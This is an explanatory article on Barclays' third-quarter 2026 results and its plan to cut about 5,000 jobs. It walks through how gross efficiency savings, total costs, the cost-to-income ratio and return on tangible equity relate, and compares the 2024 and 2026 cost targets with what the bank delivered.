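# Barclays' third-quarter 2026 results and the savings targets behind its 5,000 job cuts

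## Barclays and how a bank measures its costs

On 22 October 2026 the British bank Barclays reported a pre-tax profit of £2.3 billion for the three months to the end of September, 12% more than a year earlier but less than analysts had forecast. It also said it was cutting about 5,000 jobs during 2026, or 5% of its workforce, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). On the results call its finance director, Anna Cross, said she expected more than £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027. Yet the bank forecasts that its total costs will fall only slightly, from about £18.5 billion in 2026 to £18.4 billion in 2027. Both the savings and the cost forecast appear in EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026). The expected fall is much smaller than the savings because of how banks count costs.

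### The bank and its divisions

Barclays is based in London and had about 93,000 staff at the end of 2025, according to *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Its chief executive is C. S. Venkatakrishnan, whom the British press usually calls Venkat. Barclays describes itself as a "diversified bank" with five divisions in the notice that accompanied its *2025 Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). The table shows what each division earned in 2025, using figures from the bank's *2025 Results Announcement* (2026).

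| Division | Main business | Income in 2025 (£m) | Share of group income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays UK | Current accounts, mortgages, cards and business banking | 8,708 | 29.9% |
| UK Corporate Bank | Lending and transaction banking for UK companies | 2,064 | 7.1% |
| Private Bank and Wealth Management | Investments, deposits and loans for wealthy clients | 1,380 | 4.7% |
| Investment Bank | Trading, advice on deals, raising money for clients | 13,055 | 44.8% |
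| US Consumer Bank | Credit cards, including a range issued with General Motors | 3,681 | 12.6% |
| Head Office | Items outside the five divisions | 252 | 0.9% |

The Investment Bank is by far Barclays' largest division. At the beginning of 2024, Venkatakrishnan wanted it to earn higher returns and become a "smaller part of Barclays" (Norman, 2026, *Barclays set for investment bank boost as overhaul in focus*). Markets then became volatile, clients traded more, and the division's share of group income rose to 48.4% in the first half of 2026.

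A bank with a lot of trading income has a particular reason to keep its fixed costs low, because that income is hard to predict, while salaries, buildings and computer systems cost much the same in good quarters and bad. In 2025 the Investment Bank's income fell from £3,873 million in the first quarter to £2,792 million in the fourth. The division spent 62p of every pound of income over the whole year, but 75p in the fourth quarter, partly because most of the year's regulatory levies fall in that quarter. Without the levies, it spent 61p over the year and 69p in the fourth quarter.

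### From income to profit

A bank's income includes net interest income, which is the interest it receives from borrowers minus the interest it pays to depositors and other lenders. This made up £7,653 million of Barclays UK's total income of £8,708 million in 2025. The Investment Bank relied far more on trading (£7,197 million) and on fees and commissions (£4,524 million).

The bank calculates its pre-tax profit by subtracting its total costs and its impairment charge from its total income, then making a small adjustment for other items. The impairment charge is the money it sets aside in the period for loans that borrowers may not repay.

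| Barclays in 2025 | £m |
|---|---|
| Total income | 29,140 |
| Operating costs | −17,040 |
| UK regulatory levies | −313 |
| Litigation and conduct | −392 |
| **Total costs** | **−17,745** |
| Other net income | +23 |
| Profit before impairment | 11,418 |
| Impairment charge | −2,279 |
| **Pre-tax profit** | **9,139** |

Barclays calls its total costs "total operating expenses". Its "operating costs" are a narrower figure that leaves out the levies and the litigation and conduct charges. The difference was about £700 million in 2025, and a third of it came from a single £235 million charge for compensating customers over motor finance, the loans people take out to buy cars. A charge like that raises total costs without adding to the cost of running the bank, and it can make the following year's savings look larger than they were. The £18.5 billion and £18.4 billion forecasts are for total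 costs.

Barclays reports impairment separately from costs, and an efficiency programme does little to reduce it. Impairment depends on who has borrowed and on economic conditions. The US Consumer Bank accounted for £1,521 million of the 2025 charge, two-thirds of the total, while holding about 7% of the group's loans and debt securities. If American cardholders stopped repaying their debts, Barclays could have a poor year even with lower running costs than any rival.

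Analysts at other banks and research firms forecast each line of this calculation, and the average of their forecasts is called the consensus. When a newspaper reports that profit "missed expectations", it usually means that profit was below the consensus. Barclays compiles and publishes a consensus for its own results but does not endorse it. For the edition of 31 January 2025, Barclays (2025) collected forecasts from 16 analysts, including some at Goldman Sachs, UBS and Morgan Stanley, and averaged each line separately. The lines may not add up exactly because some analysts leave some lines blank.

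In that edition, analysts expected total costs of £17,172 million for 2025, and Barclays spent £573 million more. Its pre-tax profit still beat their forecast of £8,848 million by £291 million, because income was over £1 billion higher than expected. Data firms average forecasts from different sets of analysts, so two reports on the same results can quote slightly different expectations. *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) used the bank's own consensus for the third quarter of 2026, which was £2.4 billion.

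### What counts as a saving

The most common measure of a bank's efficiency is the cost-to-income ratio, which is total costs divided by total income. A lower ratio indicates greater efficiency. In 2025, Barclays had costs of £17,745 million and income of £29,140 million, giving a ratio of 61%, down from 62% in 2024. The ratio fell even though total costs rose by 6%, because income rose by 9%. A bank can therefore meet a target for a lower ratio while its costs rise.

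Barclays uses the term "structural cost actions" for one-off charges, such as severance pay, that it takes now to lower its costs later. Its official definition is vague: "Cost actions taken to improve future financial performance." These charges came to £285 million in 2025 and £273 million in 2024, and they count towards total costs in the year the bank takes them. Job cuts therefore tend to raise a bank's costs before they reduce them. In 2023, Barclays warned investors that it was considering ways to reduce structural costs and help future returns, and that the fourth quarter might include material extra charges as a result, Fortune (2023) reported.

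Gross efficiency savings are the spending that a bank removes through efficiency measures, before counting new spending from inflation, investment and growth. A bank can therefore report gross savings even if its total costs rise.

Suppose a bank spends £100 a year. It saves £6 by closing some offices, retiring old software and cutting some jobs, but spends £5 more on pay rises and new systems. Its gross savings are £6, but its total costs fall by £1, to £99.

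Both numbers are correct. Without the efficiency measures, the bank would have spent £105, which is £6 more than it did. But the £6 alone doesn't show whether total costs will rise or fall. If the pay rises and new systems had added £8, the bank would have spent £102 and could still have announced £6 of gross savings. If its income had also grown from £160 to £170, its cost-to-income ratio would have improved from 62.5% to 60%, even though its spending had gone up.

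One-off charges complicate the comparison further. Suppose £2 of the original £100 was severance pay, and the bank pays no severance in the second year. Total costs then fall by £2 before any efficiency savings. If the bank still finishes at £99 after gross savings of £6, it must have added £7 of other spending, not £5.

An outsider can also check the £99 total more easily than the £6, because the total appears in the bank's accounts. The £6 is less certain because it rests on the bank's own judgement of what it would otherwise have spent. That is no reason to dismiss it, since any business that cuts costs has to make such an estimate.

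Parts of Barclays' 2025 results resemble those of the invented bank. At the UK Corporate Bank, efficiency savings offset inflation, but operating costs still rose by 6% to £989 million because the division was investing in growth. Total costs at Barclays UK rose by 13% to £4,882 million, mostly because of inflation and the cost of running and absorbing Tesco Bank, which Barclays had bought in November 2024. Barclays said it was reinvesting the division's savings. Across the group, total costs rose by £1 billion despite £700 million of gross savings, according to Barclays' *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

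### Why a profitable bank cuts costs

Barclays' shareholders want to know how much of their capital the bank used to make £9.1 billion before tax in a year, since they could invest that capital elsewhere. The usual measure is return on tangible equity (RoTE), which is the profit that belongs to ordinary shareholders as a share of their equity, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets.

Barclays calculates RoTE by starting from pre-tax profit. In 2025 it subtracted tax of £1,926 million, then just over £1 billion belonging to minority shareholders in its subsidiaries and to holders of other equity instruments. That left £6,175 million for ordinary shareholders. Their tangible equity averaged £54.6 billion over the year, which gives a RoTE of 11.3%. For a single quarter, the bank scales the profit up to a full year, so the £1,195 million it earned for ordinary shareholders in the fourth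 quarter of 2025 gave a RoTE of 8.5%.

Businesses can rank very differently by RoTE than by profit. The Investment Bank made the largest profit of any division in 2025, £3,092 million after tax and other deductions. But it used £29.1 billion of tangible equity, more than half of the group's, and so returned 10.6%. Barclays UK made less profit but returned 20.7%, because it needed only £11.8 billion of tangible equity. Venkatakrishnan applied the same measure in his plan for the Investment Bank, making a pledge about its RoTE rather than setting a target for its share of revenue, as Norman pointed out.

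Lower costs raise RoTE directly. If Barclays had spent £500 million less in 2025 and nothing else had changed, it would have kept some £395 million after tax at about 21%, and RoTE would have been 12.0% instead of 11.3%. Higher income could have had the same effect, but it usually costs money to earn. If each extra pound of income had cost as much to earn as the average pound did, Barclays would have needed nearly £1.3 billion more income to match a £500 million cut in costs, even before allowing for any additional bad loans. Management also has much more control over costs than over income, which depends on interest rates, markets and customers.

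The calculation holds only if total costs fall by £500 million. If the bank makes gross savings of £500 million but spends the money on something else, that year's RoTE does not change.

Part of the plan is to invest the savings. EconoTimes described the October measures as an effort to lower costs and fund investment, and 杨 reported that the bank's slides also presented structural cost-cutting as a way to free up money to invest. Venkatakrishnan said in February that the bank would "invest further" in its service to customers over the next three years while using new technology, including AI, to become more efficient. Barclays has promised investors better returns, so paying for new systems by cutting existing spending is easier to defend than letting total costs rise.

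Still, Barclays cannot use the same pound of savings to raise returns and fund investment in the same year. If it keeps the pound, returns rise at once. Spending it on software instead leaves total costs unchanged, and shareholders gain only if the software later brings in more income or cuts costs further. That may well be the better use of the money, but the benefit takes longer to show up in the results.

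## Third-quarter profit: higher than a year before, lower than forecast

Barclays' income rose by 3% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit for ordinary shareholders rose by 13% to £1.65 billion, according to the German finance site onvista (*Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht*, 2026). Pre-tax profit rose by 12% to £2,322 million. Both income and pre-tax profit were below analysts' forecasts. The 12% rise also overstates the bank's improvement, because a large charge for motor finance and a loss on a single borrower had reduced profit in the third quarter of 2025. Without those two items, pre-tax profit in that quarter would have been about £100 million higher than in the third quarter of 2026.

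### Income, costs and profit

The table compares the quarter with the figures in Barclays' *Q3 2025 Results Announcement* (2025). It combines costs and impairment in one line, equal to income minus pre-tax profit.

| £m | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 7,167 | about 7,370 | +3% |
| Total costs and impairment, less other net income | −5,090 | about −5,050 | −1% |
| **Pre-tax profit** | **2,077** | **2,322** | **+12%** |
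| Profit for ordinary shareholders | 1,457 | about 1,650 | +13% |

Income rose by about £200 million and pre-tax profit by £245 million, so costs and impairment together fell by roughly £40 million. onvista attributes the profit rise to lower impairment, while the Emirati newspaper البيان's *باركليز يعلن نمو أرباحه 12% بدعم من خفض تكاليف الأعمال* (2026) attributes it to lower business costs and stock-market trading. Both costs and impairment may have fallen, in which case each fell by less than roughly £40 million.

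The same arithmetic gives a rough cost-to-income ratio. In the third quarter of 2025, Barclays had total costs of £4,497 million, or 63% of income, and an impairment charge of £632 million. If impairment had been the same in the third quarter of 2026, total costs would have been about £4.4 billion, or 60% of income. Impairment was lower, so costs must have been somewhat higher. If impairment fell by £175 million, the size of two unusual credit charges in the 2025 quarter, total costs were about £4.6 billion, or 62% of income. On these assumptions, the ratio improved slightly, mostly because the motor finance charge was not repeated.

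RoTE also depends on the bank's tangible equity, which has probably changed since the third quarter of 2025, when it averaged £55.1 billion and RoTE was 10.6%. On the same equity, a quarterly profit of £1.65 billion gives a RoTE of 12.0%. But average tangible equity had grown by £4.1 billion in the year to that quarter, and if it grew by as much again, RoTE was about 11.1%, which would still be an improvement.

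Barclays kept its forecast of a RoTE above 12% for 2026, while analysts expected 12.5%, according to 杨. The first half of the year makes that forecast fairly easy to meet. Profit for ordinary shareholders rose 17.2% year on year to £5,837 million in the first nine months, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Чистая прибыль Barclays за III квартал выросла на 17,2%* (2026), whose headline wrongly gives 17.2% as the rise for the third quarter alone. If average tangible equity for 2026 is £4 billion higher than in 2025, Barclays needs a profit of about £1.2 billion in the fourth quarter to reach 12%, which is what it earned in the weak fourth quarter of 2025.

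Profit growth slowed in the third quarter, however. Subtracting third-quarter profit from the nine-month figure leaves about £4.19 billion for the first half, 19% more than a year earlier. Third-quarter profit rose 13%, even though the same quarter a year earlier was relatively weak.

### The five divisions

Barclays' income grew by 9% in the third quarter of 2025, three times as fast as in the same quarter of 2026. Growth slowed most in the US Consumer Bank and the Investment Bank.

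| Division | Income in Q3 2025 (£m) | Growth in Q3 2025 | Income in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays UK | 2,253 | 16% | Higher |
| UK Corporate Bank | 522 | 17% | Higher |
| Private Bank and Wealth Management | 335 | 3% | Higher |
| Investment Bank | 3,083 | 8% | About £3,130m, up 1% |
| US Consumer Bank | 941 | 19% | Flat or slightly lower |

The entries for 2026 combine several press reports. According to onvista, income was roughly flat at the Investment Bank and the US Consumer Bank, and growth came mainly from wealthy clients and from British households and companies. *Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares* (2026) reports higher income in every division except the US Consumer Bank. Norman puts the Investment Bank's growth at 1%.

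Based on those reports, the Investment Bank added only about £50 million of the £200 million rise in group income. If income was flat at the US Consumer Bank and Head Office, the two British divisions and the private bank together added the other £150 million or so, which is growth of about 5%. If income at the US Consumer Bank fell, they grew slightly faster.

Some of the slowdown was bound to happen. Barclays bought Tesco Bank after the third quarter of 2024, so the added income lifted growth at Barclays UK to 16% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Tesco Bank no longer added to growth because its income was already included in the 2025 figure.

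The US Consumer Bank is harder to explain this way. Its 19% growth in 2025 came partly from higher prices and partly from the General Motors card portfolio, which Barclays took over during that quarter. Those cards should have brought in at least as much income in 2026, yet the division did not grow.

British income has had steadier support from what Barclays calls its structural hedge. Many customers leave money in current accounts for years at little or no interest. The bank invests an equivalent amount at fixed rates for several years, so that its income does not change with every move in interest rates. As investments made at low rates mature, the bank replaces them at higher rates. The hedge covered £233 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of that quarter's results call, and Barclays said the investments maturing in 2027 would be yielding about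 2.1%. If it could reinvest at 3.5%, say, every £10 billion that matured would add £140 million to its annual income.

Net interest income is fairly easy to forecast, and Barclays' figure for the third quarter of 2026 was £3.91 billion, exactly what analysts had expected. Their forecasts for trading were much less accurate.

### Where the results missed the forecasts

Press reports used two sets of forecasts. Norman used the analyst consensus that Barclays published on 16 October, which was about £2.4 billion of pre-tax profit and £3.3 billion of income at the Investment Bank. Barclays explained in its October 2023 edition of the consensus that analysts enter their forecasts on Visible Alpha, a data platform, and that the bank may leave out any that contain an obvious error or use a different basis.

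杨 gives more detailed forecasts but does not say who compiled them. Where the two sets overlap, they agree after rounding. The table uses 杨's figures but lists the £7.37 billion as the bank's total income, which 杨 mislabels as profit.

| £bn | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 7.62 | 7.37 | −0.25 |
| Pre-tax profit | 2.44 | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| Net interest income | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0 |
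| Investment Bank income | 3.32 | 3.13 | −0.19 |
| FICC trading | 1.28 | 1.01 | −0.27 |
| Equities trading | 0.84 | 1.01 | +0.17 |
| Investment banking fees | 0.661 | 0.656 | −0.005 |

FICC is trading in fixed income (bonds and interest-rate products), currencies and commodities. Income from it was £270 million below the forecast, more than the £250 million shortfall for the whole bank. Other parts of the bank may still have missed their forecasts.

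A very good quarter in equities trading, which beat its forecast by £170 million, offset much of the shortfall in FICC. Together, the two account for only £100 million of the £250 million by which the bank's total income missed forecasts. Trading and fees explain about £105 million of the Investment Bank's £190 million shortfall, which leaves about £85 million in the rest of the division, including its International Corporate Bank. Income outside the Investment Bank was about £60 million short. These smaller differences are less reliable than the FICC figure, since the average forecasts for different lines may draw on different analysts. Still, the forecasts were too high in several parts of the bank.

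In pounds, profit missed analysts' forecasts by half as much as income did. Costs and impairment totalled about £5.05 billion, against a forecast of £5.18 billion, so Barclays offset some £130 million of the income shortfall by spending less than expected, setting aside less for bad loans, or both. The profit miss was larger in percentage terms, at 5% against 3% for income, because profit is a much smaller number.

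### Equities and fixed income

The headline on Norman's preview, two days before the results, described Barclays as "set for investment bank boost". Equities trading did provide a boost, with income up 47% from £690 million a year earlier to just over £1 billion. FICC income fell by 19%, from about £1.25 billion to about £1 billion.

A trading desk makes much of its money by buying shares or bonds from one client and selling them to another at a slightly higher price, often holding them for a while in between. Volatile markets usually help, because clients want to change their holdings and the desk can charge a wider margin. But volatility also makes the desk's own holdings riskier, and the desk gains little if clients put off trading.

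Norman attributes the jump in equities to volatility caused by the US-Iran war, and notes that Wall Street's banks had a similar quarter. In FICC, Barclays' clients traded less in rates (government bonds and contracts tied to interest rates) and in credit (mostly company bonds). Norman also mentions macroeconomic headwinds, but the term is vague. Lower client activity is a more useful explanation because it accounts for why equities had an excellent quarter and FICC a bad one in the same unsettled markets.

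Analysts correctly expected a rise in equities, with their forecasts implying an increase of about 23%. The forecasts also implied a rise of about 3% in FICC, but were wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

An undated commentary by IFR, a capital-markets trade publication, called Barclays' equities desk "a major laggard" against American rivals and said the bank had trailed them even in FICC, its core strength. The commentary appears to describe the third quarter of 2025. If so, the 47% rise in equities reflects a recovery from a weak result as well as a boost from the war, and FICC fell from a base that was already unimpressive.

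Together, the two desks earned about £85 million more than a year before, a rise of 4%. Equities brought in about £320 million more and FICC about £240 million less. The rest of the Investment Bank brought in slightly less than in 2025, so the division's income grew by only 1%.

The division supplied 42% of the group's income in the quarter, down from 48.4% in the first half. Venkatakrishnan has wanted it to be a smaller part of the bank since 2024, but this drop came from poor results in bonds.

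### How far the 12% rise reflects better business

The comparison with 2025 makes Barclays' profit growth look stronger, chiefly because the cost of motor finance compensation reduced profit in the earlier quarter. British lenders have to compensate some customers who took out car loans without being properly told about the commission the dealer received. In the third quarter of 2025, Barclays added £235 million to the money it had set aside for this, bringing the total to £325 million.

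There is a good case for leaving that charge out when judging growth. It concerned old loans and fell in that quarter because the bank revised its estimate then. On its full-year results call, Barclays listed it among the costs it did not expect to repeat. Without the charge, the bank's cost-to-income ratio for the third quarter of 2025 would have been 59% instead of 63%. Its pre-tax profit would have been £2,312 million, which is £10 million less than the 2026 figure, so almost all of the 12% rise disappears.

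Two credit charges also reduced profit in the 2025 quarter. One was about £110 million for a single Investment Bank borrower. The other was £65 million for the newly acquired General Motors cards, because accounting rules require a bank to set aside money for expected losses on loans as soon as it acquires them. The table removes the three charges one after another.

| Pre-tax profit | Q3 2025 (£m) | Q3 2026 (£m) | Change |
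|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2,077 | 2,322 | +11.8% |
| Without the motor finance charge | 2,312 | 2,322 | +0.4% |
| Also without the single-borrower charge | 2,422 | 2,322 | −4.1% |
| Also without the charge on the General Motors cards | 2,487 | 2,322 | −6.6% |

The case for removing the single-borrower charge is weaker. When those results came out, Venkatakrishnan was asked about the bank's exposure to Tricolor, an American company that sold and financed used cars. "The surprise was the fraud", he said, adding that lenders have to be prepared for all outcomes, including fraud, according to City AM's *Barclays shares rise after new buyback launch and jump in income*. If so, a loss like this is an occasional cost of lending and belongs in the results.

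Barclays' impairment charge, its measure of bad loans, supports that view. The bank expects the charge to average 0.50% to 0.60% of its loans a year over good times and bad. In the third quarter of 2025 the charge ran at an annual rate of 0.57%, within that range even with the £110 million loss. Without the loss, the rate would have been about 0.47%, below the range.

The 2026 quarter also included a one-off charge of £201 million for structural cost actions, such as severance, which are meant to lower later costs. Adding it back raises Barclays' pre-tax profit to £2,523 million. A fair comparison needs the same adjustment for 2025, when such charges came to £285 million over the whole year. Barclays mentioned them as one reason for higher costs in that year's third quarter, so some of the £285 million fell in that quarter. An even split across the four quarters would put the amount at about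 £71 million.

| Structural cost actions assumed for Q3 2025 | Growth without them or the motor finance charge | Growth also without the single-borrower charge |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | +9.1% | +4.2% |
| £71m (a quarter of the year's total) | +5.9% | +1.2% |
| £101m | +4.6% | 0% |
| £150m | +2.5% | −1.9% |

The middle column is probably the fairest measure, because it includes ordinary bad loans but excludes the motor finance charge and restructuring costs. It suggests that profit grew by roughly 3% to 6%, at most about half the reported rate. Even this may overstate growth, because Barclays has taken structural cost actions year after year. A shareholder could reasonably argue that a charge that recurs every year is part of the cost of running the bank, in which case the 0.4% in the earlier table is more accurate.

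The three unusual charges of 2025 came to £410 million. If nothing else had changed, costs and impairment would have fallen by that amount in 2026, but they fell by only about £40 million. Other spending and provisions for bad loans therefore rose by about £370 million. Structural cost actions explain at most £201 million of that increase, and less once the 2025 charges for such actions are subtracted. At least £170 million must have come from elsewhere, in a quarter when Barclays was already cutting jobs.

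## The cost targets Barclays set in 2024 and 2026, and what it delivered

Barclays' costs were rising despite its savings long before the third quarter of 2026. In February 2024 it promised about £2 billion of gross efficiency savings by 2026, but forecast that its costs would still be £1 billion higher than in 2023. It has since made the savings, but its costs have risen by far more than £1 billion, and it has dropped the cost target it had set in pounds.

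### The charge at the end of 2023

The charge Barclays had warned of in 2023 came to £927 million and reduced fourth-quarter pre-tax profit to about £0.1 billion. It also lowered full-year RoTE from 10.6% to 9.0% and raised the full-year cost-to-income ratio from 63% to 67%.

Anna Cross told analysts in February 2024 that the £927 million charge covered people, property and infrastructure, according to AllMind's transcript, *BCS Q4 2023 Earnings Call*. About half of it fell in Head Office and related to a business that processes card payments for shops, a German consumer lender that Barclays was selling, and an office lease in Canary Wharf that it was giving up. Much of the Head Office charge consisted of write-downs of goodwill and other intangible assets, which lower the value of a business in the accounts but are not payments to departing staff. The £927 million is therefore a poor guide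 to how many jobs Barclays cut.

Cross expected the charge to pay for itself in just under two years, with about half of the savings arriving in 2024.

Barclays excluded the charge when it set its new plan, so it used a starting cost figure of £16.0 billion instead of the £16.9 billion in its accounts. Its £17 billion target for 2026 was 6% above that starting figure but only slightly above the costs in the accounts.

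### The February 2024 plan

Barclays set out how it would get from £16 billion to £17 billion in Barclays' *Simpler, Better, More balanced* (2024), its presentation to investors.

| Planned change in costs, 2023 to 2026 | £bn |
|---|---|
| Costs in 2023, without the £0.9bn charge | 16.0 |
| Gross efficiency savings | −2.0 |
| Inflation | +1.2 |
| Investment | +0.2 |
| Regulation and control | −0.1 |
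| Business growth | +1.7 |
| **Costs in 2026** | **17.0** |

The savings were large enough to cover inflation with £0.8 billion to spare, but Barclays expected to spend £1.7 billion more a year on growing the business. It wanted this spending to raise its income by £4.6 billion, from £25.4 billion to about £30 billion. Each extra pound of income would cost 37p, compared with 63p for each pound of existing income. If the plan worked, the cost-to-income ratio would fall to about 57%, even though total costs would rise.

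The ratio target was therefore "high 50s", alongside a RoTE above 12% and at least £10 billion paid to shareholders over the three years. Barclays also formally targeted total group operating expenses of about £17 billion, according to the announcement reproduced in TipRanks' *Barclays targeting RoTE of greater than 12% in 2026*. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB said the targets "set a high bar", in The Independent's *Barclays reveals £2bn cost-cutting overhaul as profits fall*.

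Barclays expected £1 billion of the £2 billion savings in 2024 and the rest over the following two years. Barclays UK and the Investment Bank would each contribute about £0.7 billion. Only a quarter of the total would come from the 2023 charges. The remainder depended on efficiency investments, some of them already made, and on further structural cost actions of £200 million to £300 million a year.

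The growth spending was the weakest part of the plan. Raul Sinha, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked on the call how permanent the £1.7 billion was, and how much of it Barclays could cut if the economy turned out differently. Cross had already said she expected these costs to "flex in line with income". That is plausible for bonuses, which a bank can reduce after a bad year, but much less so for new computer systems or a newly acquired business, where most of the spending continues regardless of income.

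### Savings and costs in 2024 and 2025

Barclays made the £1 billion of savings it had promised for 2024. Barclays (2025) told analysts in its results speech that it had closed more than a quarter of its branches in 2024 and retired about 200 old software applications. Over two years, it had also cut by 20% the number of systems its traders used to record trades and price risk.

Total costs came to £16.7 billion, slightly less than the £16.9 billion of 2023 but £0.7 billion more than the figure without the charge. At the start of the year, Cross had said she was happy with analysts' forecasts of about £16.5 billion. A £90 million motor finance charge and two months of Tesco Bank's costs, about £60 million, account for most of the excess over those forecasts.

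Halfway through its three-year plan, Barclays had achieved two-thirds of the planned £2 billion in savings but only half of the planned income growth, according to MoneyAge's *Barclays exceeds expectations in first-half results* (2025). It saved £700 million in 2025, against a target of £500 million, which brought total savings to £1.7 billion by the end of the year.

Tesco Bank accounted for about £400 million of that year's £1 billion rise in costs, Barclays said on its full-year call. A quarter of the £400 million was the cost of absorbing the business, and much of the rest came from running two sets of systems until Barclays could move Tesco's customers onto its own. Litigation and conduct charges, including motor finance, added £172 million. That means costs in the rest of the bank rose by about £440 million after the £700 million of savings, so inflation, investment and growth must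 have added roughly £1.1 billion there.

Barclays' purchase of Tesco Bank is a good explanation for why costs rose in 2025, but not for why they passed £17 billion a year early. Barclays had announced the purchase before it published the 2024 plan, and Cross said at the time that the plan included it.

New spending grew faster than Barclays had planned. Costs rose by about £1.7 billion between 2023 and 2025, excluding the £927 million charge, and would have risen by about £3.4 billion without the £1.7 billion of savings. The 2024 plan allowed for a £3.0 billion increase before savings over three years. Higher litigation and conduct charges explain about £0.4 billion of the £3.4 billion, but even without them, costs before savings rose about as much in two years as the plan allowed for three. Exchange rates don't explain the 2025 increase, since a weaker dollar lowered the bank's reported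 costs that year.

Income had also grown quickly, by £3.7 billion, or about four-fifths of the planned three-year increase. Cross said the savings had contributed to "10% positive jaws" since 2023, meaning that income had grown by 10 percentage points more than costs. That figure is right only if 2023 costs include the £927 million charge, which brings them to £16.9 billion. Income rose by 15% over the two years, and costs rose by 5% from that base. Costs rose by 11% from the £16.0 billion on which Barclays based its plan, which reduces the gap to about 4 points.

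Barclays booked about £1.5 billion of structural cost actions from the last quarter of 2023 through 2025, less than the £1.7 billion they save each year. The full cost was higher, because the £1.5 billion excludes the bank's investment in the new technology that made the savings possible.

### The February 2026 targets

In February 2026 Barclays kept most of its targets for that year, raised the one for income and added a new set for 2028. The table shows both plans alongside Barclays' 2025 results, published the same day.

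| | Set in February 2024 for 2026 | Result by end of 2025 | Revised target for 2026 | Target for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTE | Above 12% | 11.3% | Above 12% | Above 14% |
| Total income | About £30bn | £29.1bn | About £31bn | Growth above 5% a year from 2025 |
| Cost-to-income ratio | High 50s | 61% | High 50s | Low 50s |
| Total costs | About £17bn | £17.7bn | None | None |
| Gross savings | About £2bn, 2024–26 | £1.7bn | Not restated | About £2bn, 2026–28 |
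| Payments to shareholders | At least £10bn, 2024–26 | £6.7bn | At least £10bn, 2024–26 | Above £15bn, 2026–28 |
| Investment Bank's share of risk-weighted assets | About 50% | 55% | Mid 50s | About 50% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and trading positions, adjusted for how risky they are, and they determine how much capital it must hold.

The two savings targets overlap in 2026, so adding them would count that year twice. If Barclays meets the second target exactly, it will have saved £3.7 billion over the five years from 2024 to 2028. The payments to shareholders overlap in the same way.

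Barclays dropped its £17 billion cost target in two steps. In February 2025 it stopped presenting the figure as a separate target in its slides, and instead described costs of about £17 billion as "consistent with" its targets for income and the cost-to-income ratio. A year later the figure was gone, and only the ratio remained. By then costs were £0.7 billion above the old target, so Barclays could have met it only by making a large net cut, its first of the plan.

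The ratio is an easier target when income is growing, though dropping a target is reasonable if the business has changed. If income grew by 5% a year from 2025 and costs stayed at £17.7 billion, income would reach £33.7 billion in 2028. The ratio would then fall from 61% to 53%, so Barclays could reach the low 50s without cutting costs.

Barclays did not plan to reduce its costs much either. Cross expected about £300 million of one-off costs from 2025 not to recur, and said the £2 billion of savings, spread roughly evenly over the three years, would more than cover inflation and business growth. Around £200 million of the savings would come from Tesco Bank. But annual investment costs would rise by about £800 million by 2028, partly because Barclays was buying Best Egg, an American online lender, for $800 million. Those figures put costs in 2028 at no more than about £18.2 billion, slightly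 below the £18.4 billion that the bank now forecasts for 2027. Cross said costs would grow modestly in 2026 and be broadly stable after that.

Cross said Barclays was choosing higher long-term returns over a stronger RoTE in the short term, and the bank planned to double its annual investment, excluding acquisitions, by 2027. Barclays UK was the exception, as its costs were due to fall in each of the three years while the bank finished absorbing Tesco Bank.

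The 2028 plan therefore depends heavily on income. White (2026) reported for Reuters that analysts said meeting the new targets would rely on growth in the United States. Barclays earns 50% to 60% of its investment banking revenue there.

### More charges in July 2026

In the first half of 2026, Barclays' return on tangible equity was 14.8%, and its cost-to-income ratio improved to 55% from 58% a year earlier, according to interactive investor's *Barclays firing on all cylinders*. In July the bank raised its income target for the year again, to about £31.5 billion.

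Barclays also said it would spend some of the extra profit on cutting costs. It had taken about £100 million of structural cost actions in the first half and expected up to £500 million more in the second, Cross said in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Barclays Bank PLC Earnings Call* (2026). That would bring the year's total to as much as £600 million, twice the usual amount. The third-quarter charge of £201 million counts towards the second-half figure, leaving up to about £300 million for the fourth quarter.

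Press reports gave other figures. Cross told reporters that the bank would spend up to £300 million on structural cost actions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Barclays first half profit beats forecasts at 6.1 billion* (2026). AJ Bell's *Barclays quarterly profit beats hopes but higher costs peg back shares* (2026) reports £450 million of extra costs in the second half, the same £300 million plus up to £150 million for changes to investment bankers' pay.

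The difference probably comes from which costs are counted as extra. Barclays normally takes about £300 million of structural cost actions a year and had taken £100 million by June, so £200 million of the £500 million would have been expected anyway. The other £300 million was new.

Venkatakrishnan said the measures would give the bank "greater cost flexibility from 2027 onwards". The clearest example is that from 2027 Barclays will give its highest-paid staff less fixed salary and more variable pay, which it can reduce when income falls. Cross expected the structural cost actions to return about 100% within 12 months, so £500 million spent in late 2026 would add about £500 million to gross savings in 2027. That is roughly twice as fast as the payback she had forecast for the 2023 charge, probably in part because much of the earlier charge consisted of write-downs, which don't produce savings.

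Cross said the targets would not change, including the high-50s ratio for 2026, but she did not promise that total costs would fall.

### How the 2024 plan turned out

Barclays met its savings target six months early. It saved another £350 million in the first half of 2026, which took the total since the start of 2024 to £2.05 billion. It should also meet its target for payments to shareholders. It had announced £9 billion by July, and the final dividend planned for 2026, about £1.2 billion, would take the total past £10 billion. RoTE and the cost-to-income ratio were both comfortably better than their targets at the half-year, but a gain from selling the American Airlines credit card portfolio helped, and most of the restructuring charges fall in the second half.

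Barclays postponed from 2026 to 2028 its target of reducing the Investment Bank to half of the group's risk-weighted assets, blaming delays to new capital rules that would have increased the risk-weighted assets of other divisions. In October, it also forecast 2026 costs of £18.5 billion, £1.5 billion above its £17 billion target.

Some of that is due to income. In the second quarter of 2026, Barclays set aside about £200 million more for pay in the Investment Bank, to bring costs into line with the division's income. This was as much as the whole bank's gross savings in the quarter. Bankers who bring in more revenue expect larger bonuses, and turning that revenue away to keep costs at £17 billion would make little sense.

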